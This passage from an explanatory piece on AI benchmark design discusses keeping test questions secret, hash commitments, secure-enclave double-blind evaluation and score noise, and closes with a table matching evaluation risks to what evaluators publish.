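The paper recommends keeping questions secret while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. For the American SAT, the College Board keeps the questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise tests face-recognition systems on secret images and publishes detailed reports, including analyses of demographic bias. Both organisations had years to build a reputation that a new AI evaluator would lack. Published specifications can also help developers train for the test, so this arrangement protects the questions but may not encourage training as broad as a secret list can.

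*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes making the secrecy temporary. Organisers would publish the rules in advance but keep even the types of task secret. Developers would submit a fixed version of each model before the organisers revealed the tasks, and the organisers would run every model with the same software and then release everything. To show that they hadn't altered the tasks, the organisers would first publish a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file is edited. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar scheme that records the commitments on a blockchain. A hash proves that the tasks stayed the same, but not that they were good or that no developer had seen them. Each event would also need entirely new tasks, since developers could practise on the old ones.

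Testing can reveal secret questions, because an evaluator usually has to send them to a commercial model through the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this using a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. The evaluator and the developer each check a signed record of the software inside the enclave. The evaluator then sends in the questions and the developer sends in the model, and neither can see what the other has sent. In a trial, the researchers tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions from MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks.

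The method replaces trust in the developer with trust that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't conspire. In the trial, the model and the cloud service both belonged to Google, so the evaluator still relied partly on the developer. The enclave also doesn't help outsiders judge the questions.

Secret tests tend to produce noisier rankings when fresh questions are so expensive that the evaluator can afford only a few. If one model solves 90% of such questions and another 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the weaker model will come out ahead about one time in seven on a test of 100 questions. On 1,000 questions this would almost never happen. In the earlier models of competition, noise had the advantage of giving developers less reason to race, because a small lead made less difference to the ranking. But noise also rewards a developer that enters many variants and publishes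 the luckiest, so a small secret test needs a strict limit on entries.

### Matching the choice to the risk

Some of these measures conflict. Releasing every task after a test lets outsiders check the test but gives developers material to practise on. Detailed scores help users, but they also make a hidden test easier to exploit. The best choice depends on which risk matters most for the benchmark.

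| Main risk | What to publish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developers neglect skills outside the test | The rules in advance, and only a few tasks from a secret list that keeps changing | Noisier scores, and constant work to find missing skills |
| Developers learn hidden answers from repeated scores | A new score only when it clearly beats the developer's previous best | Small real improvements go unreported |
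| Users need different rankings | A few fixed rankings, based on a larger hidden test | Some users find no ranking that suits them |
| A developer reaches first place by training on a few datasets | Win rates beside average scores, with a limit on variants | Win rates change when other models join the list |
| Developers have prepared unequally | Scores after equal practice, as in tune-before-test | The evaluator needs practice material and permission to train the models |
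| Outsiders don't trust the evaluator | A fingerprint of the tasks before the test, and everything afterwards | Every round needs new tasks |
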